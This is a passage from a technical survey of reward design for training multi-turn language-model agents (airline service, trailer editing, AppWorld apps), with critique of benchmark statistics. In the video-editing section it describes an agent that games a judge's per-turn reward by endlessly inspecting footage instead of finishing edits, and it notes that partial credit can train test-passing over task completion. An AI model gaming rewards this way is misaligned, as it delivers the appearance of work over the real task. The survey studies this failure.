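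The test is also small, with 200 attempts, and attempts at the same task aren't independent. If they were, an agent with a success rate of 68% would complete about 21% of tasks in all four attempts, not 44%. With independent attempts, the standard error of a difference between two runs would be about 5 points, so a 14-point difference would be unlikely to arise by chance. The true uncertainty is larger, and the 5-point figure also leaves out variation between training runs, since the paper reports no repetitions. The recalibrated rewards' lead of 1.5 points over the outcome reward is a difference of three attempts out of 200.

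Small changes in the model can also have large effects in this test because the agent always chooses the most likely token. During training, it instead sampled tokens at random, and both runs with the larger model succeeded about 56% of the time. If the probability of a correct tool call rises from 49% to 51%, an agent that samples at random makes that call only slightly more often, but the agent in the test switches from the wrong call to the right one.

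With 200 attempts, each is worth 0.5 percentage points, so the reported success rates of 63.8% and 66.7% are impossible unless the researchers left some attempts out. Completing 53.0% of 50 tasks is also impossible, since that would be 26.5 tasks. The 4-billion-parameter agent with recalibrated rewards scores between 59.1% and 66.7% in one table and 69.3% in another. Its headline result is 66.7%, the top of the first table's range, although a later version scored 68.0%.

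The abstract highlights that the trained 4-billion-parameter model beats GPT-4.1, which scored 49.4%. The model already beat GPT-4.1 before training, with a score of 63.8%. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), who introduced τ²-bench, measured 56% for GPT-4.1 on the benchmark's airline tasks.

### Dependence on the reference calls

Turn-level rewards of this kind need a reference solution for every training task, and the reference may not be the only correct one. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes the solutions in τ²-bench as one valid way to resolve each request. Under the recalibrated rewards, the agent loses 0.1 for a database change that isn't in the reference, even if the change is a legitimate step towards the right result. An agent that reaches the same result by another route still earns the outcome reward.

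An error in the reference solution makes both rewards wrong. Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. Some reference solutions cancel flights that the airline's rules forbid cancelling, so an agent that correctly refuses gets neither the outcome reward nor the reward for an exact match. Modecrua and colleagues trained on this original version of the tasks.

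The database check also rewards inaction. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the original airline tasks, because the correct outcome in those tasks is an unchanged database. Penalising state changes outside the reference could favour inaction further, although the paper doesn't report that its agents became passive.

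Turn-level rewards are more useful when the customer makes a mistake. Barres and colleagues had annotators review 100 airline conversations with a simulated customer. The customer made mistakes in 47 of them, and in 13 the mistake made the task impossible. An outcome reward penalises everything the agent did in such a conversation, while rewards for reference calls still give credit for the calls the agent got right.

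The agents may also have seen many of the test tasks in some form, although Modecrua and colleagues describe the training and test tasks as non-overlapping. Barres and colleagues present the airline part of τ²-bench as a verified version of the original, with clearer instructions and revised checks. Its database also has the same numbers of customers, flights and reservations. The scores may therefore partly reflect memorised solutions. Any memorisation matters less for comparing rewards, because every run used the same training tasks.

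### Other rewards for turns in service tasks

In *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Multimodal Tool-Use Agents*, Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on tasks modelled on τ-bench's retail domain. This was seven months before Modecrua and colleagues reported what they believed were the first published reinforcement-learning results on τ-bench. GPT-4.1 compared each turn with the reference calls and scored it 1 if correct, 0 for a minor problem and −1 for a serious mistake, with at most one −1 per rollout. A completed task added 10 points, a serious mistake subtracted 5, and the correct turns together added at most 5.

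When Tan and colleagues attached each of these scores to the end of its turn in PPO, training became unstable and the reward fell below that of PPO with only the outcome reward. Training was stable when they combined the scores into one number for the whole rollout. They suggest that separate rewards rely too heavily on the judge scoring each turn correctly, and that turns after a serious mistake receive too little penalty. With GRPO, the combined score raised retail success from 51.3% to 53.9%, or three more tasks out of 115. The turn scores therefore helped mainly by ranking whole rollouts, much as partial credit does.

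A simpler experiment in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated by a Free 8B Language Model* (2026) supports the same conclusion. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 35.6% on multi-turn tasks when trained with one advantage per rollout, and 33.0% when each turn had its own advantage based on a language model's score. The turn advantages weren't relative to a group average, so a turn with a positive score was reinforced even if every other rollout did better.

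Turn-level credit did help in a more closely matched experiment. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) scored the agent's actions by the customer's next reply instead of by reference calls. Everything the agent did since the previous reply gets +1 if the customer confirms a proposal, supplies the information the agent asked for or ends the conversation satisfied, and −1 if the customer asks for clarification, objects or changes their mind. The trainer compares these scores across rollouts and adds half of the resulting advantage to the full outcome advantage. Modecrua and colleagues' hybrid formula roughly reverses this weighting, adding 30% of the outcome advantage to the full turn rewards.

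Zhao and colleagues trained each model three times with and without this credit, using the same simulated customer, starting model and training settings. They then tested the agents on nine sets of tasks from three versions of the benchmark. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Model and reward | Airline, τ-bench | Airline, τ²-bench | Airline, τ³-bench | All nine sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
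| 8 billion, outcome | 28.0 | 32.0 | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| 8 billion, outcome and reactions | 37.3 | 38.0 | 40.0 | 40.6 |
| 14 billion, outcome | 36.0 | 34.0 | 40.0 | 42.5 |
| 14 billion, outcome and reactions | 38.0 | 38.0 | 40.7 | 52.7 |

The overall average was higher with the added credit in all three pairs of runs at both sizes. Most of the improvement came from telephone support, which wasn't part of the reinforcement learning. The larger model's success on those tasks in τ²-bench rose from 26.3% to 83.6%. The airline gains were smaller and, individually, mostly within the noise of a 50-task test. On the original retail tasks, the smaller model fell from 52.2% to 43.8%.

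In a single run with the 8-billion-parameter model, assigning the positive and negative scores at random removed the benefit, as did crediting each reaction to the wrong stretch of conversation. The benefit seems to come from what the reactions reveal about the agent's preceding steps, not just from giving turns different advantages. Scoring turns by customer reactions requires no reference solution, but the reactions can mislead. A customer may object because the agent correctly enforced an airline rule, or confirm a booking that contains an error. In this experiment, the simulated customer labelled its own reactions for the trainer. Real customers don't do this, so a developer using real conversations would have to infer the labels from the text.

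## Video-editing agents: a judge that scores every turn

A developer who wants to reward single turns in video editing can ask another language model to judge them, since there is no list of reference tool calls and no customer whose replies show how the work is going. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, did this with agents that edit film trailers. When the judge's scores kept the same weight throughout training, the agent earned higher and higher scores but often failed to finish its edit. The agent did better than one trained on the outcome alone when that weight fell to zero partway through training, with most of the gain on the longest task.

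### Four stages of a trailer

Zhao, Cao and Hu matched the released trailers of 49 films to the original footage and divided each trailer into short segments. They built tasks for four stages of editing, following the approach of *AgenticVBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional post-production work.

| Stage | What the agent does | Turns before training |
|---|---|---|
| Content Selection | Picks the shots that belong in the stretch from 21 to 36 candidates | 22.3 |
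| Narrative Sequencing | Puts the correct shots in order | 15.3 |
| Rough Cut | Chooses where each shot starts and ends | 21.8 |
| Fine Cut | Chooses the dialogue, music and transitions, and renders the video | 87.2 |

One Fine Cut task covers 13 seconds of the trailer for *Deadpool & Wolverine*. The agent receives eight shots in their final order, five pieces of dialogue (some of which don't belong), and a music track that is not lined up with the picture. It has to submit a list of its decisions and a finished video. The agent can see images but can't hear, so its tools turn sound into transcripts, loudness measurements and descriptions of the music.

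A program scores the first two stages by comparing the agent's answer with the released trailer. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, supplies about half of the Rough Cut score and all of the Fine Cut score. For Fine Cut, it grades seven items from 0 to 4, including whether the dialogue is intelligible and whether the music suits the picture. Some grades take the released trailer into account, but an edit that differs from it can still earn full marks. A missing or invalid file scores 0.

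The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on 716 tasks from 43 films and tested it on 81 tasks from the other six. Training lasted 50 updates of 16 tasks each, a little more than one pass through the training set. In the runs that used rewards, the agent made eight attempts at each task, each limited to 100 turns.

### Adding the judge's scores to the outcome

Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judges the turns. It reads them in blocks of ten and scores each turn three times, and the trainer averages the scores. The judge follows these rules:

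- A turn scores +1 if it uncovers new information relevant to the task, makes a verified correction or clearly advances the edit.
- It scores 0 for routine work, such as saving a file or reporting progress.
- It scores −1 for an error, a false claim to have checked something, or persistent repetition.
- The judge abstains if it lacks the evidence to decide.

The advantage of a turn is then

A(turn) = outcome advantage + λ × process advantage

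The outcome advantage is the usual GRPO one, and the constant λ sets the weight of the judge's scores. The process advantage compares a turn's score with other rollouts' scores at the same turn number, as in Modecrua and colleagues' method for airline agents. But the process advantage here doesn't add up the scores of later turns, so the judge's score for each turn has to capture that turn's value by itself.

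Zhao, Cao and Hu compared three versions. The first trained on the outcome alone, with λ at 0, and the second kept λ at 0.5 throughout. The third kept λ at 0.5 until update 20, lowered it to 0 by update 30 and trained on the outcome alone for the last 20 updates. They tested each agent four times on every task and averaged the scores, which range from 0 to 1.

| Training | Content Selection | Narrative Sequencing | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | All 81 tasks |
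|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 |
| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 |
| Fixed weight | 0.482 | about 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 |
| Lowered weight | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 |

With the fixed weight, the agent did worse than the outcome-only agent on every stage except Fine Cut. On Content Selection it scored below the untrained model and close to the 0.478 it would have got by selecting every shot. The lowered weight gave the best overall result, and nearly nine-tenths of its lead over outcome-only training came from Fine Cut. On the other three stages, the lowered-weight and outcome-only agents scored within about 0.05 of each other.

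### Good turns and unfinished edits

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising during training, while the outcome reward fell after update 30. Tests of the final agents show how their behaviour differed:

| Average per rollout | Untrained | Outcome only | Fixed weight | Lowered weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 41.7 | 45.1 | 82.4 | 56.9 |
| Tool calls | 61.4 | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 |
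| Images viewed | 32.2 | 84.2 | 143.6 | 129.8 |
| Share that ran out of turns or text | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |

The fixed-weight agent made more than three times as many tool calls as the outcome-only agent. Before training, the model needed about 15 turns to put shots in order. The fixed-weight agent took about 85, as many as it used for Fine Cut. Like the circling bicycle, which collected reward without reaching its goal, the agent kept gathering evidence, and 44.1% of its rollouts hit a limit before it gave a final answer.

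Zhao, Cao and Hu suggest that inspecting footage and checking work helped at first, but that continued reward for these habits then led the agent to use up its budget on them. The fixed-weight agent scored 19% lower overall than the outcome-only agent, and 44% of its rollouts ran out of budget. Unfinished edits alone could explain the lower score, but the paper doesn't report how many of the rollouts that ran out of budget had already saved a usable answer.

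The way the trainer compares turns may have encouraged the delay. Suppose that on turn 30, three rollouts inspect new footage and score +1, while a fourth has saved its edit and ends with a routine report, which scores 0. The process advantages are +0.5 for each inspection and −1.5 for the closing report. With λ at 0.5, the report's process advantage contributes −0.75 to its total. Even if the edit was better than average, with an outcome advantage of +0.5, the total is −0.25, and training makes the agent less likely to finish at that point. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

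The rule against repetition would also catch few cases. It applies only when an agent runs the same command, with matching results, on three turns in a row. An agent that looks at slightly different frames each time doesn't trigger it, and might earn credit for finding new information.

Other changes are harder to attribute to the judge. Reasoning grew from 618 characters per turn under the outcome reward to 761 with the fixed weight and 1,035 with the lowered weight. But the judge never received the agent's separate reasoning text, so any effect on its length must have been indirect. Training on the outcome alone raised the number of images viewed from 32 to 84, so the agent didn't need a process reward to learn to look at the footage.

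A fixed weight doesn't always lead to this failure. The process reward is based on *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), which added judge scores to the outcome at a fixed weight. An agent that operated a computer through its screen scored 0.33 with the judge scores and 0.31 without them. An agent that solved mathematics problems with tools scored 0.25 with them and 0.19 without. These improvements are small, and the screen agent was tested on its training tasks. It also had at most 30 steps per attempt, which limited how much reward it could earn by prolonging its work.

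### Lowering the weight during training

For update u between 20 and 30, the weight was

λ = 0.5 × (1 − (u − 20)/10)³

This falls quickly at first, to 0.36 at update 21 and 0.06 at update 25. The run continued from the fixed-weight agent's checkpoint at update 20, so both agents shared the same early training. The CURRICULUM reward for travel planners similarly began with detailed feedback and ended with the outcome alone.

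Once λ reached zero, additional inspections could raise the reward only by improving the final edit. The agent still did much of its earlier inspection of footage but finished far more often. In the last ten updates, its average outcome reward in training was 0.394, compared with 0.257 for the fixed weight and 0.356 for outcome-only training.

The comparison doesn't show that the timing of the reduction prevented the problem. Over all 50 updates, λ averaged 0.22 in this run instead of 0.5. A constant weight of 0.22 might have worked too, but Zhao, Cao and Hu didn't try one. They also saw where the fixed-weight run went wrong before choosing when to lower the weight. A developer with a new task would need a similar trial run, or some way to detect during training that the two rewards were diverging.

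### How reliable the Fine Cut gain is

Lowering the weight raised the Fine Cut score from 0.201 to 0.293, but the test has only 26 Fine Cut tasks. If the difference between the two agents' scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 across tasks, the average difference would have a standard error of about 0.04, and the gain would be a little over two standard errors. The uncertainty would be larger if tasks from the same film resemble each other, as they may. The researchers ran each test four times, which reduces noise from the agent's random choices, but they trained each version only once, so the gain may partly reflect variation between training runs.

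The score also depends entirely on a language model's judgement. One model scores the turns and another grades the finished edit, so the agent isn't graded by the same judge it trained on. But both are Gemini models and may share preferences. The paper doesn't compare the Fine Cut grades with human ratings. It also doesn't separate the quality of the finished videos from the number of invalid ones, so the gain could partly come from the agent producing fewer invalid videos.

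A second experiment with a 9-billion-parameter editing agent also favours detailed credit, though its evidence is also uncertain. In *Crayotter*, Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026) used PPO with a process reward for valid tool calls, completed files and progress through the editing stages. They then had a judge rank finished videos made for the same task. Four videos with no ties receive scores of +1, +0.33, −0.33 and −1, from best to worst. A small model trained on earlier rankings distributes each score over segments of the rollout, such as choosing footage or repairing the timeline.

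The table gives results on *AgenticVBench*, along with the share of training rollouts that received any credit from the rankings.

| Training | Benchmark score (%) | Rollouts with ranking credit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | – |
| Process reward only | 13.7 | – |
| Ranking credit at the end | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Ranking credit spread evenly | 11.0 | 0.3 |
| Ranking credit by segment | 15.7 | 49.4 |

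Yan and colleagues conclude that ranking credit has to go to the right segments, but their segment method's 2-point lead is smaller than the gap between two runs that trained on nearly the same reward. The agent with evenly spread credit received almost no ranking credit, so it trained almost entirely on the process reward. It still scored 2.7 points below the agent designed to train on that reward alone.

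The process-only agent also exported valid videos much less often than the agent trained with the segment method, in 6.7% of training rollouts from update 11 onwards compared with 81.3%. The judge needs several valid videos of the same task to rank them, so it has little to compare when an agent rarely exports one. The segment method may have helped its agent export valid videos, or an early run of successful exports may have given that agent more credit to learn from.

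### Good and bad turns in the same rollout

To explain why outcome-only training helped less on Fine Cut, Zhao, Cao and Hu measured how evenly good and bad turns were mixed. The process judge labelled every turn in one set of test rollouts from the untrained model. For a rollout with n₊ positive and n₋ negative turns, the mixing score is

2 × min(n₊, n₋) / (n₊ + n₋)

It is 0 if the turns, leaving out neutral ones, are all positive or all negative, and 1 if there are equal numbers of each. A rollout with 12 positive turns and 4 negative ones scores 0.5.

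| Stage | Positive turns (%) | Negative turns (%) | Mixing | Gain from outcome-only training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content Selection | 55.3 | 8.7 | 0.297 | +0.16 |
| Narrative Sequencing | 42.7 | 12.4 | 0.355 | +0.20 |
| Rough Cut | 44.5 | 11.9 | 0.390 | +0.15 |
| Fine Cut | 16.7 | 35.8 | 0.651 | +0.05 |

Turn-level scores can credit a good choice of dialogue separately from badly placed music in the same rollout, which outcome-only GRPO can't do. This should matter more when good and bad turns are evenly mixed. Fine Cut fits this account, since it has the highest mixing score, gains the least from the outcome reward alone and benefits the most from the judge.

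But Fine Cut also takes the most turns, starts from the lowest score and is the only stage whose scoring doesn't use a program. The untrained model made more than twice as many bad turns as good ones there, while good turns were more common in the other stages. The small gain from outcome-only training could reflect the model's lack of skill as much as unclear credit assignment. Among the other three stages, a higher mixing score doesn't consistently go with a smaller gain.

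An unreliable judge could also produce a high mixing score. If it labelled turns positive or negative at random, the score would be close to 1. This is a particular concern for Fine Cut because the process judge, like the agent, can't hear the sound, though it is instructed to abstain from claims that require listening. Its scores evidently contained some useful information, since adding them improved Fine Cut results even with the fixed weight. A stronger test would check whether turn-level scores help more on Fine Cut tasks with high mixing than on those with low mixing.

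### A target for every token

Zhao, Cao and Hu also tried self-distillation, with a frozen copy of the original model as the teacher. In one version the teacher saw the reference answer. In the other, it saw an action that Gemini 3.8 Flash suggested before each turn. The loss compares the teacher's probabilities q with the agent's probabilities p for the next token:

loss = Σ q × ln(q/p)

The sum covers the possible next tokens, with the less likely ones grouped together.

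With reference answers, the overall score hardly changed, going from 0.284 before training to 0.277. With suggestions for each turn, it fell to 0.044, and the Fine Cut score fell to zero. That agent took only 11.8 turns per task, and its reasoning shrank from 644 characters per turn to 59. In 34.9% of rollouts, it didn't look at any images.

A teacher with a suggestion in its prompt has less need to inspect footage or reason. For example, the agent might begin a turn by reasoning 70% of the time and by calling a tool directly 30% of the time, while the teacher might call the tool directly 90% of the time. If these are the only two options, the loss is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7), or about 0.79. Training reduces this loss by making the agent more likely to call a tool directly, but the agent has no suggestion to help it choose the call.

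Experiments with mathematics problems support this explanation. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026), self-distillation with worked solutions lowered the average accuracy of all five reasoning models tested. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm. A larger teacher without extra information raised a small model's accuracy from 37.2% to 39.2%, while the same teacher with a worked solution lowered it to 35.0%. Kaur and colleagues found that the extra information made the training signal discourage words such as "wait", which often mark a change of mind. In the video agent trained on suggestions, the share of turns with such signs of self-correction fell from 17.7% to 0.7%.

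Accuracy in mathematics fell by at most 17% of the original score, far less than the 84% fall in video editing, so other factors probably contributed to the larger fall. The suggestions produced gradients about 14 times larger than the reference answers did, but the optimiser adjusts for gradient size, so the updates weren't necessarily 14 times larger. How closely a rollout matched the teacher was also almost unrelated to its outcome, with a correlation of −0.007.

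The weak result with reference answers may instead have come from averaging over all tokens, which would dilute the useful part of the signal. About 47% of the disagreement with the teacher fell on 5% of the turns, which contained only 18% of the tokens. Both self-distillation runs also used one attempt per task instead of eight, so the agents learned from far fewer rollouts than those trained with rewards.

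Ding and colleagues' airline agent also stopped using tools under self-distillation. They propose using the teacher only to decide how much weight each token gets. A separate language model summarises the differences between successful and failed attempts, and the teacher receives this summary. Where the teacher's probabilities differ from the agent's, the trainer can multiply the outcome advantage by up to two. It never changes the advantage's sign, so a failed attempt can't be rewarded for matching the teacher's suggestions. Across three training runs, the agent succeeded in an average of 61.5% of airline attempts, compared with 58.3% in a single run with an ordinary outcome reward. The new method also omitted the KL penalty used in the other run, so the small improvement may not come from the teacher.

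## App-operating agents: training on the outcome alone

Pu and colleagues argue that an outcome reward often looks too sparse for long tasks because developers run too few attempts at each task and then let the policy lose its variety. They trained an agent to operate everyday apps with a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise. It completed 86.9% of the normal test tasks and 67.6% of a harder set. An outcome reward can therefore be enough for an agent of this kind. The only denser reward they tried was partial credit, so it remains unclear whether denser rewards would add anything.

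### Ninety tasks in simulated apps

The benchmark, AppWorld, simulates nine apps for about 100 fictional people. A user might ask the agent to send money to a friend or to gather statistics about the music they play. The agent calls the apps by writing a short Python program, reads the output and then writes the next program. When the agent finishes, hidden tests check whether the apps' data contain the requested changes and no unwanted ones.

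Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, on 90 tasks without example rollouts. For each of 90 updates, the agent attempted every task 32 times, with up to 50 turns per attempt. That makes 2,880 rollouts per update and 259,200 in total, which took about 2,690 GPU-hours.

The normal test has 168 tasks. The harder one has 417, some of which use apps that did not appear in training. The headline results come from one attempt at each task, with the limit raised to 100 turns. The table gives percentages averaged over four attempts.

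| Model and turn limit | Normal test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 100 turns | 32.4 | 19.7 |
| Trained, 50 turns | 79.5 | 54.6 |
| Trained, 100 turns | 83.2 | 66.1 |

The agent averages 83.2%, so the 86.9% result was slightly lucky. On the harder test, allowing the agent more turns after training added 11.5 points.

Developers had mostly trained AppWorld agents on partial credit. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025) introduced LOOP, which combines RLOO's advantages with PPO's clipping. The paper used LOOP to train a 32-billion-parameter model with six attempts per task, a reward equal to the share of tests passed, and no tasks from the hardest tier. The agent completed 71.3% of the normal tasks and 45.7% of the harder ones. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Population-Based Post-Training for Large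 Language Models* (2026) also use the share of tests passed as the reward, although in evaluation a task counts as completed only if every test passes.

### How often a group is informative

Suppose each of the n rollouts in a group succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All n succeed with probability pⁿ, and all n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of an informative group, one with both successes and failures, is what remains:

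P = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate | 8 rollouts | 32 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 28% |
| 5% | 34% | 81% |
| 50% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 8% | 28% |

With groups of 8 rollouts, a task that the agent completes 5% of the time gives no training signal in two out of three updates. With groups of 32, this falls to one out of five. The signal also disappears when the agent almost always completes a task. If the agent completes a hard task with probability p, the chance pⁿ that all n rollouts succeed is negligible, so a developer needs about ln(1 − τ)/ln(1 − p) rollouts to get an informative group with probability τ. For τ = 0.8 and p = 0.05, that is 31.4.

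When a hard task does produce a signal, a single rollout often supplies most of it. If one rollout out of n succeeds, the mean reward is 1/n and the standard deviation is √(n − 1)/n. The success lies (n − 1)/n above the mean, so its advantage is

A = [(n − 1)/n] / [√(n − 1)/n] = √(n − 1)

Each failure gets an advantage of −1/√(n − 1). In a group of 8, the one success gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. The task therefore switches, from one update to the next, between giving no signal and strongly reinforcing everything one rollout did, including its useless steps. In LOOP's experiments, dividing by the standard deviation, which produces this large advantage, lowered success by 9 points.

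When groups are larger, a smaller share of the informative ones contain exactly one success. At a success rate of 5%, that share is 83% for groups of 8 and 40% for groups of 32. A lone success is no less influential in a larger group, though, and its advantage in a group of 32 is +5.57.

By this formula, the chance of getting at least one informative group depends on the total number of attempts, however the trainer groups them. If the agent makes 8 attempts at the 5% task in each of four updates, the chance is also 81%, because the agent would still have to fail 32 times in a row to produce no informative group. A developer could therefore get the same coverage from small groups by training for longer, as long as the policy doesn't deteriorate in the meantime.

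### Policy drift

The agent saw the same 90 tasks 90 times. Each update makes the successful behaviour more likely, so the policy tries fewer alternatives, and groups with mixed results become rarer still. Researchers track this loss of variety through entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and near zero when it almost always picks the same one. Pu and colleagues use the term policy drift for this narrowing and for other ways in which the policy moves away from what the update assumes. They propose these remedies:

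- **Fresh rollouts for every update.** Trainers often split a batch of rollouts into parts and make one update from each. After the first update, the remaining rollouts come from an older version of the policy. Pu and colleagues make a single update from all 2,880 rollouts and then discard them.
- **A KL penalty.** The reference is the original model, and the weight was only 0.0001.
- **Equal weight for every action token.** The original GRPO averages over each rollout before averaging over the batch, so a token in a 20,000-token rollout counts a quarter as much as one in a 5,000-token rollout. This plays down long attempts in which the agent recovers from a mistake. Pooling all the tokens that the agent wrote removes the difference.

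They also consider the outcome-only reward a remedy, because partial credit can train the policy to pass some of the tests instead of completing the task.

Runs with and without the KL penalty learned almost identically for the first half of training. After about update 70, entropy collapsed in the run without the penalty, ending at 0.038 compared with 0.217 in the run with it. Success on a separate set of development tasks stalled at 81.6% without the penalty and reached 87.3% with it.

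### What each ingredient contributed

Pu and colleagues retrained the model six times, changing one part of the recipe each time. The success rates are for the normal test with 50 turns.

| Change | Success (%) | Difference | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | – | 0.217 |
| Partial credit instead of outcome reward | 77.7 | −1.8 | 0.194 |
| Average over each rollout first | 74.1 | −5.4 | 0.140 |
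| Hardest tasks left out | 73.5 | −6.0 | 0.093 |
| No KL penalty | 72.5 | −7.0 | 0.038 |
| 8 rollouts per task instead of 32 | 63.1 | −16.4 | 0.156 |
| Two updates from each batch | 62.1 | −17.4 | 0.036 |

Pu and colleagues trained each version only once. They tested every agent four times, which gives a standard error of about 0.5 points from the agent's random choices, but this doesn't include variation between training runs. In another AppWorld experiment with three runs per method, the standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.5 to 5.6 points. If it was 3 points here, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 4.2 points. The two largest drops would still be convincing, the drops of 5 to 7 points would be uncertain, and the 1.8-point difference for partial credit would be indistinguishable from chance. Pu and colleagues call that last difference only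 suggestive.

Partial credit also had little chance to help. It is most useful when every rollout in a group fails, and with 32 rollouts per task such groups disappeared within about ten updates. Pu and colleagues didn't try partial credit with groups of 8, where there would have been more failures to rank. Their result fits the claim that enough exploration makes partial credit unnecessary, but it doesn't show whether partial credit could achieve the same result with less compute. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that small models need staged rewards.

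The largest drops in score have several possible causes. The run with 8 rollouts per task trained on a quarter as many rollouts overall, so its lower score may be due to less training. The run with two updates per batch made twice as many updates, each from half as many rollouts. It ended with the same entropy as the run without a KL penalty but scored 10 points lower, so loss of variety can't fully explain its drop.

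LOOP's developers had found that reusing rollouts in training improved their agent's score, which was 71.3% with reuse and between 57% and 59% without it. A KL penalty slightly lowered the score. Several of them later co-wrote *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026), which reversed the finding on reuse. In its experiments, GRPO with reused batches lost nearly 90% of its entropy, while RLOO with fresh rollouts lost much less.

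Part of the cause was rounding, because training software commonly stores probabilities in a 16-bit format with few significant digits. Petrenko and colleagues prove that this rounding makes the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities look too large on average. Clipping then stops increases in probability too early and decreases too late, so promising but unlikely actions have less chance to become common. After they switched to a more precise format, a 32-billion-parameter model trained using RLOO with fresh rollouts reached 79% on the normal test and 71% on the harder one.

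The second figure is higher than Pu and colleagues' 67.6%, and they leave it out of their comparison table. Petrenko and colleagues used a larger model, so the scores don't show which recipe is better. They also rewarded the share of tests passed, and they argue that a KL penalty limits learning. Both teams' results support training on fresh rollouts, but an agent can evidently do well on AppWorld without a pure outcome reward or a KL penalty.

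Faults in the simulator mattered more than any change in the table. Similar runs levelled off near 47% before Pu and colleagues repaired their servers, and comparable recipes reached 73% to 74% afterwards. When a server crashes during a good attempt, the trainer treats the attempt as bad because its outcome reward is 0. Pu and colleagues now remove such rollouts before computing advantages, but still score a crash as a failure if the agent's own code caused it. They didn't record how many rollouts they removed. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* handles crashes by restarting the server and repeating the attempt, up to five times.

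### Credit for progress at each turn

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, ran the comparison that Pu and colleagues left out. They trained agents on the same 90 tasks with a reward for the turn at which progress occurred. Because AppWorld's tests examine the apps' data, a trainer can run them after every turn instead of only at the end. Progress Φ is the share of tests passed, counting only tests that fail at the start, so an agent that does nothing earns nothing. Each turn's reward is

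r = 0.5 × (Φ after the turn − Φ before it)

Suppose a user wants to move a wake-up alarm to 06:00 and turn off the gym and work alarms, and the task has three tests. Rollout A only reads the list of alarms before declaring the task complete. Rollout B makes every change except turning off the work alarm, and rollout C makes all three changes. The advantage of each turn has two parts. The first compares the rollout's total reward, which includes 1 for success, with the totals of the other rollouts, as in GRPO. The second is the reward from that turn onwards, minus the average of the same quantity over all turns in the group.

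| Turn | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the alarms | −1.44 | −0.69 | +1.96 |
| Sets the time | – | −0.69 | +1.96 |
| Turns off the gym alarm | – | −0.85 | +1.80 |
| Turns off the work alarm | – | – | +1.63 |
| Declares the task complete | −1.44 | −1.02 | +1.46 |

In B, the premature declaration gets the lowest advantage. Reading the alarms changes nothing, but it gets as much credit as setting the time because all the progress comes after it. Necessary lookups therefore earn credit here, which they don't under Zhou and colleagues' turn-level reward.

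Ma and colleagues trained each of three Qwen3.5 models three times with each reward. The table gives average success rates in percent, first on the normal test and then on the harder one.

| Model | Outcome reward | Partial credit at the end | Credit for each turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 66.3 / 46.5 | 65.4 / 47.8 | 71.5 / 53.0 |
| 9 billion | 72.8 / 60.8 | 74.8 / 62.2 | 78.2 / 63.9 |
| 35 billion | 75.0 / 66.7 | 76.4 / 65.1 | 78.7 / 68.1 |

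Partial credit at the end gave no consistent improvement over the outcome reward, in agreement with Pu and colleagues' result. Crediting the same progress to the turn where it happened raised success at every model size, by 3.7 to 5.4 points on the normal test. Each model's gain on that test is several times its standard error, though the standard errors are rough with only three runs.

Turn-level credit helped stronger models less. With the 35-billion-parameter model, RLOO scored 78.5% on the normal test using only the outcome reward, practically the same as with turn-level credit. Ma and colleagues point out that larger models have fewer groups in which every rollout fails. For the smallest model, 54.9% of the groups in which every rollout failed contained rollouts with different amounts of progress, so turn-level credit could provide a training signal where the outcome reward gave none.

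These agents also learned from far fewer attempts. Each run made 50 updates, each using 8 rollouts for each of 25 tasks, for a total of 10,000 rollouts, about 4% of Pu and colleagues' total. The smallest model still reached 66.3% when trained on the outcome alone, more than the 63.1% of Pu and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model with groups of 8. The models belong to different generations, which may explain much of this, but the result shows that groups of 8 can give an agent enough signal to learn. Ma and colleagues used no KL penalty either. Their runs ended at update 50, whereas the entropy in Pu and colleagues' run without a penalty collapsed only after about update 70.

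Ma and colleagues found that discounting later rewards by 5% per turn removed the turn-level reward's advantage for the two larger models. Success on the normal test fell from 71.5% to 68.5% for the smallest model, from 78.2% to 68.2% for the middle one and from 78.7% to 65.1% for the largest. With this discount, an action 20 turns before the end receives 36% of the credit for the final success. Among successful rollouts of the same task, the shortest nearly always gets the most credit, so the agent learns to take fewer turns. On the hardest tasks, the middle model's attempts shortened from 31 turns to 24, and its success rate fell from 19.4% to 9.8%.

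GiGPO, which uses the same discount by default, did even worse with the largest model. With the same progress rewards, it scored 57.0%, well below GRPO with the outcome reward. Removing the discount raised its score to 74.4%. The discount favors short solutions, which does little harm when an agent can finish a household task quickly, but an app-operating agent may need the turns it learns to skip.

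### Software repair

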